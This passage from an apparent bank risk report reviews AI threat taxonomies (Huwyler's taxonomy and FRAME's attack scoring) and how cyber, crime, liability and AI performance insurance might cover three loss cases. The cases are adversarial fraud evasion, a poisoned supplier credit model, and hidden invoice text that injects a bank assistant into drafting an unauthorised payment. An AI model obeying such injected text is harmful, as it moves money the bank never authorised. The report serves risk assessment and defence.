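The value of detection also depends on how often the event happens. Saving €300,000 on an event like the fraud case justifies spending €60,000 a year if such events happen every five years, but only €15,000 a year if they happen every 20.

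### Two attempts to make AI threats measurable

#### The AI System Threat Vector Taxonomy

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts AI threats into nine domains and links them to kinds of loss, so analysts can use them in simulations. The fraud case falls under "Adversarial" and the assistant case under "Misuse", which includes prompt injection. The credit case could go under "Poisoning" or "Supply Chain".

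To validate the taxonomy, Huwyler classified 133 incidents from a public database and found that all of them fit. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply chain for 7. The remaining nine fell under the other six domains, so at most nine of the 133 resembled the fraud case.

Complete coverage is a weak test of a taxonomy, because a single category called "AI problems" would also pass. A more useful test would be whether two people working separately put the same incident in the same domain, but Huwyler doesn't report a second classifier. The paper also describes the incidents inconsistently. The results section dates them from May to November 2025 and reports few cases of bias, but the methods section dates them from 2019 to 2025 and names bias among the most common failures.

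Huwyler did not compare any estimate made with the taxonomy to an actual loss. The taxonomy's five loss categories are confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation, and none clearly covers stolen money. A bank could use the domains as a checklist when choosing scenarios, but shouldn't treat the 61% share for misuse as a forecast of its own losses.

#### FRAME

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, rank attacks on a particular system. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about what an attacker could do and how much each kind of harm would matter. The software combines the answers with success rates from published experiments. In simplified form,

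risk score = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

Each of the three factors runs from 0 to 1. Among attacks on a model that ranks customer reviews on a shopping site, the highest score was 5.984, for an attacker who keeps rewriting a review until it ranks well. That method is close to how the criminals in the fraud case worked. When Shapira and colleagues assumed that adversarial training cut the attack's success rate to 30%, the score fell to 1.795.

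FRAME's evaluation covered six real systems, none of them in banking. The developers who had filled in the questionnaires said whether they agreed with the top threats, and three specialists rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. But the specialists discussed their answers as a group and saw FRAME's rankings without first making their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had started by ranking the threats independently.

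The success rates also have limitations. A language model extracted them from academic papers, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. More than half the papers concerned computer vision, where attackers have more freedom than with card payments. The specialists also suggested adding a question on how many attempts an attack needs, since monitoring may detect a large number of attempts.

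A FRAME score can help a bank decide which attacks to examine first, but the bank still has to estimate the frequency and cost of each one. The score is not an amount of money or a number of events per year, so a score of 6 doesn't mean twice the expected loss of a score of 3.

### Insurance wording as another classification

Insurance could reduce the bank's loss, but only if the event meets the policy's trigger, the condition for the insurer to pay. Many policies don't mention AI, which leaves it unclear whether they cover AI events. Insurers call this "silent" cover, while "affirmative" cover names the AI event. Fenwick, a law firm, compares this with the early years of cyber risk, when older policies were similarly unclear.

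| Policy | Usual trigger | Fraud case | Credit case | Assistant case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Unauthorised access or a security failure | Doubtful, as the criminals entered no bank system | Possible, if the policy extends to a supplier's systems | Disputed, unless the wording includes prompt injection |
| Crime | Theft or a fraudulent payment instruction | Possible, if the policy includes card fraud | Doubtful, as the insurer may call unpaid loans a credit loss | Possible, but the model was deceived before the employee was |
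| Professional liability | A claim by someone else over the bank's mistake | Only if a customer claims | Only through the supplier's own policy | Only if someone else claims |
| AI performance | Model errors beyond an agreed level | Only if the missed fraud exceeds that level | Unlikely, as the errors are so few | Only if the policy includes the assistant's errors |

#### "Unauthorised access" and "security failure"

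Leung and colleagues treat it as an open question whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". In the assistant case, the attacker never logged in but caused the bank's software to draft a payment nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that cyber policies are generally worded for attacks by an intruder, so a company's own agent acting with valid credentials may not trigger the policy.

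A policy can define "security failure" more broadly. The cyber insurer Coalition states in *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) that its policy's definition includes AI-specific events, and that it changed the wording after concerns about prompt injection. This is the most helpful wording for the assistant case, but the article is marketing and doesn't quote the definition, so a bank would need to read the policy itself. Cover for the fraud case is still doubtful, since the model worked as designed.

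#### Who or what was deceived

Crime policies, and some cyber policies, cover payments that criminals obtain by deception. The insurer Coalition gives the example of an employee who sends $100,000 after hearing an AI-generated imitation of the finance chief's voice. Gangcuangco, in *Coalition boosts cyber policies with affirmative AI endorsement*, reports that Coalition also extended its cover for fraudulent transfers to requests made with deepfakes or other AI.

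That extension concerns AI used by the criminal. In the assistant case, the AI belonged to the bank, and the criminal needed only hidden text. An insurer could argue that the invoice deceived a program rather than a person. The bank could reply that the false draft then deceived the employee. That seems the better argument, but the result will depend on the policy's exact wording.

#### Professional liability and AI performance

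Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when someone else claims against the policyholder for a mistake. In all three cases the bank lost its own money, so its policy is of little use. In the credit case, however, the bank could claim against the supplier, whose policy might then pay, so the bank should ask whether that policy covers faults in the supplier's models.

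AI performance insurance pays when a model does worse than promised. Munich Re, which has sold its aiSure product since 2018, describes the trigger as "unexpected errors in the ongoing performance of AI models". That could include errors caused by an attacker, but a partner's description on Munich Re's website refers to performance failures "that aren't caused by malicious attacks". The partner's description suggests that a buyer should ask whether the policy covers manipulation, although it isn't policy wording.

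The agreed performance level may also allow too many errors for the cover to help. The podcast Data Science Conversations mentions a 99.9% performance guarantee for card fraud prevention. If that meant handling 99.9% of payments correctly, a bank with ten million payments in ten weeks could claim only after more than 10,000 errors. The 4,000 payments in the fraud case would not be enough by themselves, and a silent compromise is even less likely to qualify.

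### Exclusions and extensions in use in 2026

The most widely available exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard forms for insurers. Its January 2026 forms let an insurer exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover claims by others for injury or damage. One form, *Exclusion* (2025), excludes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. The trade report *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says insurers have gone from discussing such exclusions to using them. A form applies only if the insurer adds it to the policy, so a bank has to check its own policies.

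Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the forms' definition of generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses". The assistant clearly fits this definition. An insurer might also call a fraud score a "response", although the definition's examples are text, images, audio, video and code. In any case, the forms would make little difference to the three losses, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover money stolen from the policyholder.

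A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley matters more. According to Leung and colleagues, it applies to directors' liability, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, and excludes 39 of their 55 threats. If the credit model supplier's policy contained this exclusion, the bank might win its claim against the supplier but find that the supplier couldn't pay.

Other insurers are adding cover. Leung and colleagues list AI liability policies from the specialists Armilla, AIUC and Testudo, and a generative AI extension to AXA XL's cyber policy. They found nine products described as covering evasion and eight described as covering data poisoning. They based these counts mostly on public descriptions and warn that far fewer products would qualify based on the actual contracts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the new cover as a step forward but inconsistent between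 insurers, and calls for industry bodies to publish standard wording.

#### How much a valid claim would pay

Cover for AI events may have a lower limit of its own. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim. A bank could therefore receive less if it describes the fraud case as an AI event when "card fraud" would also be accurate. It shouldn't change its records to suit the claim, but it should check every policy that might apply before choosing which to claim under.

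The deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears, raises the same grouping problem as the thresholds for recording losses. With a deductible of €100,000, the bank recovers €500,000 in the fraud case if the insurer treats the 4,000 payments as one loss, and nothing if it treats each payment as a separate loss. The bank recovers nothing in the assistant case either way. The credit case lasted 14 months, so it spans at least two annual policies, whose wording may differ.

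Some insurers also exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once. That could rule out cover for the credit case if the supplier sold the same poisoned model to several banks, and the supplier would then be least able to compensate them all.

Before renewing its policies, the bank could send the insurer short descriptions of the three cases and ask it to state in writing which policy would cover each one, up to what limit, and whether linked payments count as one loss. Until it has those answers, the bank should leave insurance recoveries out of its loss estimates.
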